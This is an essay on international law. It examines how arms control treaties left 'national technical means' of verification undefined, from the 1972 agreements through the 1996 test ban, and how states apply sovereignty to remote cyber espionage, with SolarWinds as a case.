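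Governments that catch diplomats spying usually expel them for "activities incompatible with their diplomatic status". This practice gives some support to the stricter reading, because the wording suggests that both sides recognize a limit. Britain expelled 105 Soviet intelligence officers at once in 1971. But a host need not give any reason for an expulsion, so the wording may be only a polite convention. The antenna probably failed the qualifier, but the case against it is weaker than the case against the tap on the Troitsk cable.

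Failing the qualifier would have made little difference to an antenna on an embassy roof. The Soviet Union could scramble its leaders' calls or expel diplomats, but it could not lawfully enter the embassy to remove the antenna, because the Vienna Convention makes embassy premises inviolable regardless of what happens inside them.

### Bugs in the other side's embassy

The same inviolability protects an embassy from its host. In a secret investigation from 1969 to 1978, the Soviet Union found and catalogued American listening devices. According to The Brush Pass's *Unearthed File Reveals Huge Cold War-Era U.S. Bugging Operation Against Soviets*, the devices were in Soviet diplomatic buildings in Washington, New York and San Francisco, and in diplomats' apartments and cars. Some were inside concrete bricks and window frames.

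These devices were on American soil, so they did not violate Soviet territorial sovereignty. The ones in the embassy still breached the inviolability of Soviet premises, a principle about as generally recognized as sovereignty over airspace. A state can therefore collect from its own territory and still not satisfy the qualifier.

The Soviet Union did the same in Moscow and Leningrad. It hid devices in typewriters at the American embassy and consulate. The devices copied whatever the staff typed and broadcast it in bursts to KGB listening posts outside. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Cryptologic Bytes* (2024), the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles American signals intelligence, found them in 1984, after eight years. Its team took 100 days to replace the embassy's communications equipment, computers, copiers and typewriters. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki,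 2012), an NSA history, describes how the public first heard about the devices in March 1985, when CBS News broke the story.

### Removal without a treaty complaint

None of these accounts reports that either government claimed that Article XII protected a tap, a planted sensor or an embassy antenna, or accused the other of breaching the article by using one. The targeted governments responded by scrambling telephones, replacing typewriters and, in the Sea of Okhotsk, going to retrieve the device.

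*The Mission Behind Operation Ivy Bells and How It Was Discovered* reports that in 1981 American satellites spotted Soviet warships and a salvage ship anchored above the cable. Divers from the submarine USS *Parche* went to recover the recorder but could not find it. Ronald Pelton, a former NSA employee, had sold the secret of the tap to the Soviets for $35,000. According to a declassified history released by the National Archives, FBI agents confronted Pelton by playing him recordings of his 1980 calls to the Soviet embassy, so the Americans had evidently been listening to that embassy's telephone too.

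If the United States had believed that Article XII protected the tap, it could have raised the loss in the Standing Consultative Commission as a breach of the non-interference undertaking. It apparently did not, which fits the view that the tap was unprotected, but secrecy explains the silence equally well. The government guarded even the operation's name, so it was unlikely to cite the operation in a treaty complaint. In May 1986, about five years after the Soviets found the device, CIA director William Casey asked the Justice Department to consider prosecuting NBC for mentioning Ivy Bells on television.

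The Soviet Union had less reason to keep American secrets. It could have argued that the United States was using its NTM unlawfully and so breaching paragraph 1. But it would first have had to accept that taps were NTM, after years of insisting that national means and espionage were different things. It also had its own devices in the American embassy to consider. According to Crypto Museum's *Project IKAR*, the Soviets shared their file on the American bugs secretly with allied security services, and the public did not see it until 2022. Such secrecy fits a counter-intelligence service better than a government building a legal case, which would have wanted publicity.

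The Commission met in private, so a confidential complaint might not appear in the public record. Even if neither government complained, that is little evidence of what the clause means, because the two governments expressed no view about Article XII by quietly removing each other's equipment.

Their behaviour does show that they treated satellites differently from taps. Perry wrote in 1977 that obvious Soviet interference with American reconnaissance satellites would be a clear sign that arms control had failed. Four years later the Soviet Union removed the American recorder from its cable, and the ABM Treaty remained in force for another two decades. Each government apparently expected to lose a tap if the other side found it, and reserved its treaty complaints for other matters.

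## How later treaties repeated or tightened the qualifier

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, put the 1972 verification clause into most of the arms control treaties they signed over the next four decades. They adjusted parts of the clause without changing the qualifier, and they never listed the methods that count as NTM. The qualifier changed only in 1996, in a worldwide ban on nuclear tests that states outside the 1972 agreements helped negotiate. Some of those states demanded to know what NTM included.

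### The clause between Washington and Moscow

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limits underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. According to Krepon, it contains the same language as the ABM Treaty on using NTM and on non-interference. Article XV of SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed on 18 June 1979, repeats all three paragraphs of the 1972 clause almost word for word.

The delegations seem to have argued very little about the qualifier. In November 1975 their joint draft, attached to an American paper called *Joint Draft Text Modifications Required to Codify Agreed Provisions*, put disputed language in brackets, and the paragraphs on the qualifier and non-interference had no brackets. The delegations disagreed about concealment. The United States wanted each side to use its best efforts to avoid impeding verification even by accident, and both sides were trying to define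 "deliberate concealment".

One of two Soviet definitions from October 1975 covered only concealment from NTM operating in accordance with paragraph 1, meaning NTM that satisfied the qualifier. This wording would have allowed a state to hide its missile silos from an unlawful collector, a question the 1972 text had left open. The other Soviet definition omitted the condition, as did the statement that the two governments agreed in 1979. The Soviets had evidently noticed the open question but did not insist on settling it. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty settled it by banning only concealment from verification carried out in accordance with the paragraph that contains the qualifier.

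SALT II came with many agreed statements and "common understandings". Some are very detailed, such as one that measures a cruise missile's range by projecting its flight path onto the Earth's sphere. Those on Article XV all explain its paragraph on concealment, and none defines national technical means.

One SALT II understanding allowed each side to encrypt the telemetry from its missile tests, except when doing so would impede verification. That exception would make little sense unless intercepting telemetry was a legitimate means of verification. In 1970 the National Reconnaissance Office had doubted whether Soviet tolerance of camera satellites extended to satellites that intercepted signals, but by 1979 the Soviet Union had agreed in writing to leave some of its signals readable. The understanding did not specify where signals could be intercepted, so it does not show that a receiver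 hidden on Soviet soil would have been legitimate. The Senate never voted on SALT II, so the treaty never entered into force, but the understanding is still good evidence of what both governments thought NTM could do.

The INF Treaty, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the 1991 START I treaty and the 2010 New START treaty all repeated the qualifier. The CFE Treaty gave each party a "right" to use national technical means, whereas the bilateral treaties said each party "shall" use them. The 2002 Moscow Treaty had no verification provisions of its own and relied on those in START I.

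### What still protects monitoring between the United States and Russia

In 2010, when the Senate was considering New START, Krepon warned that without the treaty, the ban on interfering with monitoring satellites would rest on the Threshold Test Ban Treaty and on the INF and CFE treaties, which Moscow might leave. The INF and CFE treaties no longer support the ban. The INF Treaty ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew. Russia left the CFE Treaty in 2023, and the United States then suspended its participation.

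New START expired in February 2026. It allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments had used in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for another year if the United States did the same. But a political promise about the number of weapons would not keep the clause on NTM in force.

The remaining treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, renews automatically every five years unless one party gives notice at least six months before the term ends. It entered into force in December 1990, so its latest term would have begun in December 2025. Neither government appears to have given notice, so the treaty is probably still in force.

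This treaty's protection is narrower than New START's was, because it covers only NTM that verify a limit on underground tests. A satellite that photographs both test sites and missile bases would probably be protected, since Russia could hardly blind it to the bases without also blinding it to the test sites. A system that is no use for monitoring nuclear tests would get no protection.

### The wording of the 1996 test ban

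The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), which bans all nuclear explosions and is open to every state, repeats the qualifier and adds "including that of respect for the sovereignty of States". Under Article IV, paragraph 5, no party "shall be precluded from using information obtained by" NTM in a manner that satisfies this extended qualifier. For verification, the treaty relies mainly on the International Monitoring System (IMS), a global network of seismic and other stations whose data all parties share. A party that suspects a test can also request an on-site inspection.

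The treaty is not in force because it needs ratification by 44 named states, and only 35 of them have ratified it, according to a declaration published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan. The declaration counts 187 signatures and 178 ratifications in total. The United States has signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Paragraph 5 is therefore evidence of what states were willing to write, but it does not yet bind anyone as a treaty rule.

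Besides the sovereignty words, paragraph 5 differs from the 1972 text in two ways. The older phrase "shall use" could suggest a duty to monitor, whereas paragraph 5 only stops the treaty from being read as a ban on using the results. Paragraph 5 also makes "information" the object of "using". Read literally, the qualifier might then cover what a state does with a photograph but not how the state took it, so that even pictures from an illegal overflight would be usable.

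That reading is probably wrong. Paragraph 6 forbids interference with NTM "operating in accordance with paragraph 5", which makes sense only if paragraph 5 regulates collection. The American government's commentary on the verification article, *Article IV*, likewise explains that a party may not destroy, blind or jam another party's NTM if that party uses them consistently with international law.

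Paragraph 6 also preserves each state's right to protect sensitive places and activities unrelated to the treaty. The 1972 clause had no such exception. Under the 1996 text, a state may cover an unrelated weapons factory, but it would struggle to justify attacking a satellite overhead that also monitored test sites.

The commentary on *Article IV* also comes close to giving an official American definition of NTM. It lists a state's own sensors of the types used in the IMS, along with reconnaissance satellites, ships, aircraft and ground stations with other sensors. Secret agents, cable taps and planted devices are not on the list. But the list is expressly incomplete, and it comes from one government's explanation to its own legislature. The list also includes aircraft without restricting where they fly, so excluding a U-2 flight over foreign territory still depends on the qualifier.

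### The objection that the treaty would legitimize spying

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the treaty by consensus from 1994 to 1996. Johnson (2009), an analyst who reported on the talks at the time, writes in the history *Unfinished Business* that delegations discussed NTM from the beginning and resolved the issue only at the very end. One difficulty was that the term meant different things to different delegations.

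The United States wanted to allow any kind of data to support a request for an inspection. It cited Iraq, whose advanced nuclear programme was discovered in 1991, as proof that states could not rely on an international system alone. China and Pakistan wanted to exclude all information from NTM. Both said they had been victims of false American intelligence, and objected that only a few rich states owned such systems and could choose whom to accuse.

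Russia took a position between them. It accepted national data of the kind the IMS collected but wanted to exclude human intelligence and communications intercepts, both of which it called espionage. This is striking because Russia succeeded the Soviet Union, which had agreed to the 1972 clause, and much communications interception takes place from satellites, ships and foreign ground stations. Russia was not necessarily contradicting SALT II, since telemetry comes from a missile under test and is not a conversation. But it drew the line by what a system collected rather than where the system was.

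Iran proposed a complete draft treaty in February 1996 that would have based inspections only on IMS data, though the treaty organization's staff could have considered other information as a supplement. India shared the worries about espionage, according to Johnson, but its main proposed changes concerned nuclear disarmament and which activities to ban.

As compromises, France suggested giving IMS data and national data different weight when deciding on an inspection, and South Africa suggested that the treaty organization evaluate the national data. The United States rejected both ideas and called the issue a "treaty breaker". The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) attributes the US position to hints in Washington that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would refuse to certify to the Senate that the treaty was verifiable unless they had clear permission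 to use NTM.

On 28 June 1996 Jaap Ramaker of the Netherlands, who chaired the negotiations, presented a text that allowed national technical means subject to the qualifier. The Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seventh Hundred and Forty Third Plenary Meeting* (1 August 1996) contains the objections to it.

Sha Zukang, the Chinese ambassador, said that China would never allow a treaty to legitimize espionage, "as it infringes upon national sovereignty". He called it a major concession that China could now accept "purely technical" NTM as a supplementary basis for an inspection. In return, China wanted the treaty to exclude human intelligence and espionage completely and to specify which NTM it allowed. Sha complained that the text had no clear definition of NTM and that "Nobody knows the full content of NTMs." China also wanted the information to be technical and open to checking.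 For example, a state that suspected an underground explosion should have to produce seismic data that distinguished the event from an earthquake.

Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador, asked for legally binding assurances that NTM did not include espionage or human intelligence, and he wanted the treaty to spell out the permissible means. He said Pakistan would reserve the right to protect its jurisdiction from foreign intrusion, "whether technical or physical". That phrase goes further than the objection to human spies because it treats some technical collection as intrusion too, though Akram did not explain which kinds.

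John Holum, the head of the American arms control agency, had spoken before either of them. He urged the Conference to send Ramaker's text to the United Nations without change and said that the practical choice was between this treaty and none. He defended the treaty's verification system in general terms but did not discuss espionage.

### What the objectors obtained

Ramaker made a statement for the record on 14 August instead of adding a definition or an express ban on espionage. He emphasized that verification would rest on objective information limited to the subject of the treaty, with full respect for the sovereignty of states. Paragraph 2 of Article IV already contained those assurances, so the statement added little new content.

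China did win a change in the voting rule. Under Ramaker's text, approving an inspection took a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member Executive Council, or 26 votes. China originally wanted two-thirds, or 34, and the United States eventually accepted 30. Johnson calls this the only substantive amendment to the June text.

The voting rule partly addresses the fear of espionage, which a definition might not have done. Nobody could rule on whether a method of collection was lawful under the 1972 agreements. A state that wants an inspection under the test ban has to persuade 30 council members, and some may refuse to rely on evidence if the state will not explain where it came from. The council can also penalize a frivolous or abusive request. But it cannot stop a state from spying, and a government could use a secret source to decide where to look and then present only its seismic data.

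Whether the final text excludes espionage depends a good deal on who agreed that it does. Johnson wrote in 2009 that the qualifier was "a phrase understood to exclude espionage", but did not say who understood it that way. The Acronym Institute, which she co-founded, attributed this understanding to the Russians in its 1997 account. The 1997 account is closer to the events, more cautious and more plausible, because China and Pakistan would have had little reason to ask for an express exclusion in August if everyone had shared that understanding.

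The United States may have had several reasons for refusing express wording. It may have wanted to use reports from human sources, or feared that any list would expose its technical systems or omit future ones. Reopening one paragraph might also have encouraged other delegations to reopen theirs. The refusal therefore does not prove that the treaty permits espionage, but it does show that the parties considered express wording and did not adopt it. Because the demands were public, this is better evidence than most of the 1972 drafting record.

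### Did the sovereignty words change the rule?

The commentary on *Article IV* attributes the sovereignty language to "a number of states" that had reservations about including NTM in the treaty. It does not name them, though China and Pakistan fit the description best. The United States answered that respect for sovereignty was already a generally recognized principle of international law, so mentioning it added no constraint.

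The grammar supports the American view. "Including" introduces an example of something already covered, so the phrase treats respect for sovereignty as one of the principles the qualifier had always included. The 1972 wording already excluded the U-2 because of that principle.

The rules on inspections also suggest that paragraph 5's reference to sovereignty added no new restriction. Paragraph 37 of Article IV lets a state base an inspection request on technical information obtained by NTM consistently with generally recognized principles of international law, but it doesn't mention sovereignty. If the reference in paragraph 5 had added a restriction, information that a state could not use under that paragraph could still have supported a request to inspect another country. That would have been a bizarre result, since the objectors feared inspections most.

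The best argument that the phrase changed the rule is that negotiators do not usually fight for words that have no effect. States that distrusted NTM presumably expected some benefit from the phrase, but they could have benefited without changing the rule. With the phrase in the text, a government that relies on paragraph 5 can't easily argue that the need to verify a treaty overrides sovereignty, or that "generally recognized principles" refers only to matters such as the use of force. The other side can answer those arguments by citing the 1996 text, whereas under the 1972 text it would have had to rely on general law.

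The phrase does not settle what respect for sovereignty requires. Sha said that espionage infringed sovereignty, which resembles the Soviet claim of the early 1960s that observing a state's guarded secrets was an intrusion even from orbit. The test-ban treaty cannot have adopted that whole theory, because it requires the parties to examine satellite monitoring as a possible addition to the international system, and China itself had proposed including satellites in the IMS. Observation from space must therefore be compatible with sovereignty in the treaty's sense. Whether an agent's work or a concealed device is compatible still depends on the same disputed law.

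The timing also suggests that the objectors did not think the reference to sovereignty was enough. If the voting rule was the only substantive change after June, that reference must already have been in the text when Sha and Akram spoke on 1 August, yet both still asked for an express exclusion of espionage. They may only have wanted extra certainty.

The addition therefore probably spelled out part of what the 1972 qualifier already meant. It is only modest evidence about the 1972 agreements, because the test ban had many more negotiators and a different purpose, and never entered into force. The test ban also does not count as a later agreement on the meaning of the ABM Treaty, because the negotiators in Geneva were not trying to interpret that treaty.

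### Why the term stayed undefined

When two governments repeat a phrase for decades without defining it, they may agree on its meaning or they may both prefer to leave it vague. For satellites, there is strong evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed and so had no need for a definition. Neither delegation disputed the qualifier or the non-interference paragraph in 1975, and the SALT II understanding on telemetry depended on both sides accepting that some interception was legitimate.

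That explanation does not work for the disputed methods. By 1996 the United States was pressing for a new treaty to admit any kind of data, while Russia wanted to exclude communications intercepts as espionage. Because these positions concerned a new treaty, they do not prove that the two governments had read the 1972 words differently. But they make it hard to believe that repeating those words had produced a detailed common understanding of NTM.

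Secrecy partly explains why the treaties did not list permitted systems or prohibited methods, but this explanation became weaker over time. Nixon had referred openly to satellites in 1972, so the governments that signed SALT II could have named satellites without revealing much. Naming the other permitted systems would have been more dangerous, because an opponent might have learned from a complete list what to hide from. A list of prohibited methods might have ruled out operations that the governments wanted to continue.

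Chesterman sees little prospect of a general convention on intelligence gathering, because most states would not accept the limits they might want to impose on others. The same reluctance probably kept NTM undefined. China and Pakistan could demand a definition in 1996 partly because they had less to lose from one, as they expected other states to monitor them more often than they would use their own systems. The United States had far more to lose.

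## How states apply sovereignty to remote network intrusion

A state can intrude on a foreign network without sending an aircraft, an agent or a device across the border. Its operators can stay in their own country and instruct a computer abroad to send back copies of its files. The location rule that separates satellites from spy planes does not settle whether this is lawful, because the operators are outside the target state but the computer is inside it.

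By mid-2024 more than 30 states had published their views on how international law applies to cyber operations, according to Just Security's *Austria’s Progressive Stance on Cyber Operations and International Law*. They disagree about whether sovereignty is a rule that a state can breach or only a principle behind other rules. Those that accept the rule disagree about whether an intruder breaches it just by entering a computer, or only by stopping the computer from working or interfering with the work of the government of the country where the computer is located.

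If the intruder only copies data, the disagreement about effects matters more than the disagreement about whether sovereignty is a rule. A government that rejects the rule and one that accepts it but requires damage will both conclude that the copying did not breach sovereignty.

### Whether sovereignty is a rule

In 2018 the British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said that current international law contained no rule against violating sovereignty through cyber activity, beyond the ban on intervention. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) restates the reasons. Custom or a treaty must clearly establish any prohibition, and the general concept of sovereignty is too vague to supply a further one for cyber operations. Intervention requires coercion, and secretly copying files does not force the victim to do anything. On this view, a remote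 intruder who only copies files would break no general rule, though he might break a particular treaty.

A 1949 judgment against Britain is awkward for this view. In 1946, British warships swept mines from the Corfu Channel, in Albanian waters, without Albania's permission. Britain told the International Court of Justice that it needed the mines as evidence because mines there had earlier damaged two of its destroyers. The court held that the minesweeping had violated Albanian sovereignty, so it evidently thought that a state could breach sovereignty even by gathering evidence. But the British navy was physically in Albanian waters, so a British lawyer can accept the judgment and still deny that it covers operators who intrude into foreign networks from their own country.

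Most legal specialists seem to disagree with Britain. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (Schmitt and Vihul, 2017) reports that the experts who wrote the two editions of the Tallinn Manual, a study of international law on cyber operations, unanimously accepted sovereignty as a binding rule that states can break.

The American position is less definite than the British one. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, a page in an online legal reference work, quotes a March 2020 speech by Paul Ney, general counsel of the US Department of Defense. Ney said that states had not shown enough consistent practice or sense of legal obligation to establish a general ban on cyber operations in another state's territory without its consent. Part of his reasoning was that many states had said nothing in public about widely known intrusions, so they could not have agreed that all such intrusions were unlawful.

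The following year, the American contribution to the United Nations' *Official compendium of voluntary national contributions* (2021) was more cautious. The United States wrote that remote operations on foreign computers do not violate international law "per se", but could do so in certain circumstances even if they involve neither force nor intervention. This leaves room for a further rule, which Britain says does not exist, but the United States did not explain what that rule would forbid. It thought the case for legality was clearest where an operation has minimal effects or none. An intrusion that only copies data would usually fit that description.

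In his 2020 speech Ney also said that international law does not forbid espionage "per se", even when it involves entering foreign territory physically or through a network. The words "per se" probably reconcile this with the position of the United States in 1960, when it did not claim a right to fly the U-2 over the Soviet Union. Those flights were unlawful because they entered Soviet airspace, not because they were espionage. Entering a foreign computer could also be unlawful for some reason other than being espionage, so the same words weaken Ney's remark as a defence of remote intrusion.

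In a 1999 assessment, his department's lawyers had thought that states might well come to regard unauthorized electronic intrusion as a violation of sovereignty, perhaps even as the equivalent of physical trespass. According to *Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, some governments are reluctant to accept a sovereignty rule because they value the freedom to operate in foreign networks more than the protection the rule would give their own. The United States had much the same interest in 1996, when it resisted a definition of NTM.

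### What effect a breach requires

Independent experts wrote the Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) with sponsorship from the CCDCOE, NATO's cyber defence research centre in Estonia. The manual is not binding, but many governments explain their own positions by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Its Rule 4 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty, and the commentary to the rule is an attempt to identify which operations do.

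Most of the experts thought that an agent violates a country's sovereignty by entering it without its consent and plugging a USB stick carrying malware into a computer there. They proposed two tests for remote operations: how far the operation infringes the target state's territorial integrity, and whether it interferes with or usurps an inherently governmental function.

Physical damage is the clearest infringement of territorial integrity. Loss of function can also be one, for example when a machine stops working until someone replaces a part. The experts could not agree on whether operations that affect only data are infringements, or whether installing malware is one if it has no other effect. Copying is less likely to qualify than either, because the original file stays in place and nothing stops working.

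However, few real intrusions consist only of copying. An intruder may also install software or create a false account to stay connected. Roguski (2019), in *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace*, observes that planting a surveillance program damages a system's integrity as well as its confidentiality. If installing one is enough to breach sovereignty, much remote espionage is unlawful even under a test that does not count copying.

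Under the governmental-functions test, an intrusion can violate sovereignty without causing damage. A state interferes with a governmental function if it alters records so that another government cannot collect taxes or hold an election. It usurps a governmental function if, for example, its police search a server abroad for evidence without the local state's consent. Copying a private company's files would not normally do either.

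France proposed a stricter test. The French Ministry of Defense's *Droit international appliqué aux opérations dans le cyberespace* (2019) treats any unauthorized penetration of French systems by a state as at least a possible breach of sovereignty. It defines a cyberattack to include deliberate harm to the confidentiality of information, so data theft can qualify as one even if every machine keeps running.

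Roguski gives the best legal argument for this approach. Breaking into a computer in another state can count as exercising power on that state's territory, which the *Lotus* judgment forbids unless some rule permits it. An intruder does more than a satellite that receives a signal, because he makes a foreign machine act on his instructions.

Anyone who opens a foreign website also makes a foreign machine act on instructions, so the French test must depend on the lack of authorization rather than on the remote control itself. That is workable, since national laws against hacking already use authorization as a test, and Roguski counts the overlap with those laws as an advantage. But authorization usually comes from the computer's owner, while the right supposedly infringed belongs to the state. Supporters of the French test need to explain why a company's password marks the limit of a state's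 territory. They could answer that a foreign police officer who breaks into a locked house violates the sovereignty of the state where it stands, even though the house belongs to its owner.

### The Tallinn experts on espionage

Under Rule 32 of the Tallinn Manual, peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, but the method a state uses might. This is close to the view that lawyers should judge each spying operation by what the spy did.

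According to CCDCOE, most of the experts thought that calling an operation espionage does not make it lawful. An intruder who damages a power station's computers while looking for documents has violated sovereignty, whatever his purpose. A minority thought that states had accepted an exception for espionage that would excuse some otherwise illegal operations. Their argument resembles the one for agents on foreign soil and has the same weakness, which is that governments caught spying seldom claim a right to do it.

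They also disagreed about whether a theft of data can be unlawful simply because it is so serious. The majority said no, because legality depends on the method and not on the value of the data. A few disagreed, and gave the remote theft of another state's nuclear launch codes as an example of a violation of sovereignty. Their view is attractive in that extreme case but hard to apply, since somebody would have to decide how dangerous a secret must be before copying it breaches a rule about territory.

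The experts also made no exception for spying on companies. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that customary law does not prohibit economic cyber espionage, though Russell Buchan disagrees. In 2015 the United States and China promised each other not to use cyber operations to steal trade secrets for their companies' commercial advantage, and the G20 governments made a similar commitment. Those promises apply only to theft for that purpose, so they do not cover espionage for national security. The UN experts' 2015 report did not mention economic espionage among its rules for states.

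A third edition of the manual is in preparation. The CCDCOE invited experts to propose changes in light of new state practice, and contributors were still being named in June 2025, when *Professor Philippa Webb and Harriet Moynihan contribute to Tallinn Manual* (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, 2025) announced two. The 2017 experts had few official statements to work from, so a revision may be useful mainly for taking account of what governments have published since.

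### What governments have said

States' official positions differ most on whether entering a foreign computer without causing damage violates sovereignty, a question the Tallinn Manual leaves open.

| Government or group | Date | Does sovereignty itself forbid some cyber operations? | Remote entry that only copies data |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2018, 2021 | No, nothing beyond the ban on intervention | No breach of sovereignty |
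| United States | 2020, 2021 | Possibly, in certain circumstances | Not unlawful per se |
| France | 2019 | Yes | Entry may be a breach, but espionage is not unlawful in itself |
| Germany | 2021 | Yes | Probably no breach if the effects are negligible |
| China | 2021 | Yes | Probably a breach |
| Russia | 2026 | Seeks new binding agreements | Unclear |
| African Union | 2024 | Yes | A breach, however small the harm |
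| Austria | 2024 | Yes | May be a breach, even if the target is a company |
| Costa Rica | 2023 | Yes | May be a breach in some circumstances |
| Iran | 2020 | Yes | May be a breach, in public or private systems |
| Canada | 2022 | Yes | Espionage alone is not unlawful |
| New Zealand | 2020 | Yes | Espionage alone is not unlawful |

The African Union takes the clearest position. CCDCOE's *Common position of the African Union (2024)* reproduces the text, which the Union's Peace and Security Council issued on 29 January 2024. In paragraph 16, the Union declares "any unauthorized access" by a state to computer infrastructure on foreign territory unlawful, and expressly rejects a minimum level of harm. In the next paragraph, it argues that states have such unequal technical abilities that, in practice, only the most powerful could use a rule permitting harmless intrusion. The Union borrowed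 this argument from the Corfu Channel judgment, where the court used it against Britain's claim that it could collect evidence in Albanian waters.

*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that the exception for harmless espionage was never convincing and has become very hard to sustain now that the African Union, which represents 55 states, has rejected it. That number is significant because it equals more than a quarter of the UN's membership. But customary law also requires state practice, and a joint declaration is better evidence of what governments believe than of how they behave. The Union also noted that its position might evolve.

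Whether China considers penetration alone a violation of sovereignty depends on how a comma is read. CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)* lists acts that may violate sovereignty, including "unauthorized penetration" into another state's network systems, "causing disruption or damage of relevant infrastructure" or undermining that state's exclusive sovereign rights. Penetration is enough if these are three separate acts, but some effect is also required if the words about damage describe the penetration. The first reading is more likely, since China has said that no state shall engage in espionage through information technology, including the theft of important data.

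France's position is less clear. It states that penetration may breach sovereignty, but concedes in a footnote to the same document that computer espionage is not unlawful under international law, although it may be when it accompanies an internationally wrongful act. If the penetration is itself the wrongful act, the footnote protects almost no remote espionage, but if the footnote is meant to protect ordinary spying, penetration cannot always be a breach. Roguski was disappointed that France did not address this problem. The ambiguity is useful to a government that wants to condemn intrusions into its own systems without giving up its own foreign intelligence work.

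Austria went further than most European governments by mentioning companies. According to CCDCOE's *National position of Austria (2024)*, it considers that cyber espionage inside a state's territory, "including industrial cyber espionage against corporations", may violate that state's sovereignty. In its example of a violation, one state spies on another's foreign ministry, which discovers the intrusion and has to shut down its whole system for cleaning. This example is narrower than the general statement because it includes a serious loss of function.

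It is also odd to make legality depend on a shutdown that the victim orders after discovering the spy, because an undetected intruder might then have done nothing wrong. Costa Rica avoids this result by pointing to the risk at the time of entry. Malware inside a system remains a threat to it, and the victim often cannot tell whether an intruder has come to read or to sabotage. These are good practical reasons to treat intrusion as hostile, but weaker reasons to treat every intrusion as if sabotage had already happened.

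Just Security notes that a company performs no governmental function, so Austria's remark about industrial espionage fits best with a test based on entry alone. But Austria did not commit to that test, since it wrote "may" and did not explain how to tell which intrusions violate sovereignty. Iran's statement has a similar gap. CCDCOE quotes Iran as saying that "unlawful intrusion" into public or private systems abroad may breach sovereignty, which presupposes a way to tell which intrusions are unlawful.

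Germany and the Netherlands endorse the Tallinn test, according to CCDCOE. Germany added in March 2021 that negligible physical effects or minor impairments of function do not violate territorial sovereignty by themselves. Canada and New Zealand accept that sovereignty is a rule, but Just Security interprets their statements to mean that international law does not regulate pure espionage. On that reading, a government can reject Britain's view of sovereignty and still regard the copying of data as lawful.

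ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarizes a paper by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu on the positions of the 32 NATO allies at the start of 2026. Seventeen had published their own, and another ten were covered only by a European Union declaration of November 2024. Kasper and Veersalu concluded that most allies treat sovereignty as a rule and would probably see a breach in substantial harm, such as physical damage or injury, but not in negligible effects. The allies would judge the cases in between one by one. The researchers also warned that an ally's silence on a point does not mean it agrees, and that a joint declaration by 27 EU governments may conceal differences such as Austria's.

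Some of the texts also differ on whose sovereignty an intruder infringes. The African Union refers to infrastructure on a state's territory. China also includes systems within a state's jurisdiction, which could cover equipment abroad. If a company keeps its files in a rented data centre in another country, the African Union's wording lets that country complain of an intrusion, while China's might also let the company's home state complain.

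### What the United Nations has left open

UN negotiators have agreed since 2013 that international law applies to what states do with computers, but they have made much less progress on how it applies. Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism* describes the final report of a five-year working group. The report, which all members adopted in July 2025, confirmed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies in cyberspace. Under the report, a permanent body called the Global Mechanism will take over the discussion of how the law applies.

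RUSI's *UN Norms* explains that UN negotiations routinely leave out espionage because the subject is politically difficult. The consensus reports are therefore poor evidence that states either permit or prohibit remote spying. Several governments have used national statements to address the subject instead, and CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* records new ones from Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea in 2025.

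At the UN Global Mechanism's first substantive session, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026, Russia pressed for legally binding agreements on information security, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). This demand does not show whether Russia thinks remote espionage is already unlawful, because a government can want a new treaty either to fill what it sees as a gap in existing law or to make an existing rule easier to enforce.

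China submitted its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) to the same session. In it, China asks states to respect one another's "digital sovereignty", including the right to choose their own path in developing AI, and opposes the sabotage of critical infrastructure. The paper does not mention espionage or repeat the 2021 language on unauthorized penetration. China has not withdrawn that language, and a short diplomatic paper is weak evidence that it has changed its mind. Still, China could have asked the new UN body for a ban on intrusion, and it asked only for a ban on sabotage.

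### How governments described SolarWinds

A government's reaction to a real intrusion is better evidence of whether it thinks the law forbids such intrusions than its statements of legal principle, which it can make at little risk. The SolarWinds case is an unusually public example.

In 2020 intruders hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates, and the intruders then broke into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. They mainly wanted to read and copy information. When the operation became known that December, the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to disconnect Orion or switch it off.

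On 15 April 2021 the United States formally blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, for what it called a "broad-scope cyber espionage campaign". It imposed sanctions and expelled ten members of the Russian diplomatic mission in response to this and other Russian conduct. Britain also blamed the SVR and condemned Russia's behaviour as malicious. Russia denied responsibility.

The executive order that President Biden signed that day listed malicious cyber activity separately from violations of "well-established principles of international law", including respect for territorial integrity. It did not describe the cyber operations as an example of those violations. Biden responded with sanctions and expulsions, which the United States classes as retorsion in its contribution to the UN compendium. Retorsion means unfriendly acts that break no obligation. A state may use them even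 against legal conduct, so the American response also did not require a claim that Russia had broken international law.

The SolarWinds operation would probably have violated sovereignty under Austria's later example of the foreign ministry, because the victims had to take systems out of service. The US government emphasized the burden on the victims and the risk of disruption, but described the operation as espionage.

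Navarrete and Buchan's objection that states cannot accept what they do not know about is weak here, because the United States knew what had happened and discussed it in public. Still, its failure to allege a breach is only moderate evidence that it thought the operation lawful, because a government with large intelligence services has good reason to avoid legal arguments that others could use against it.

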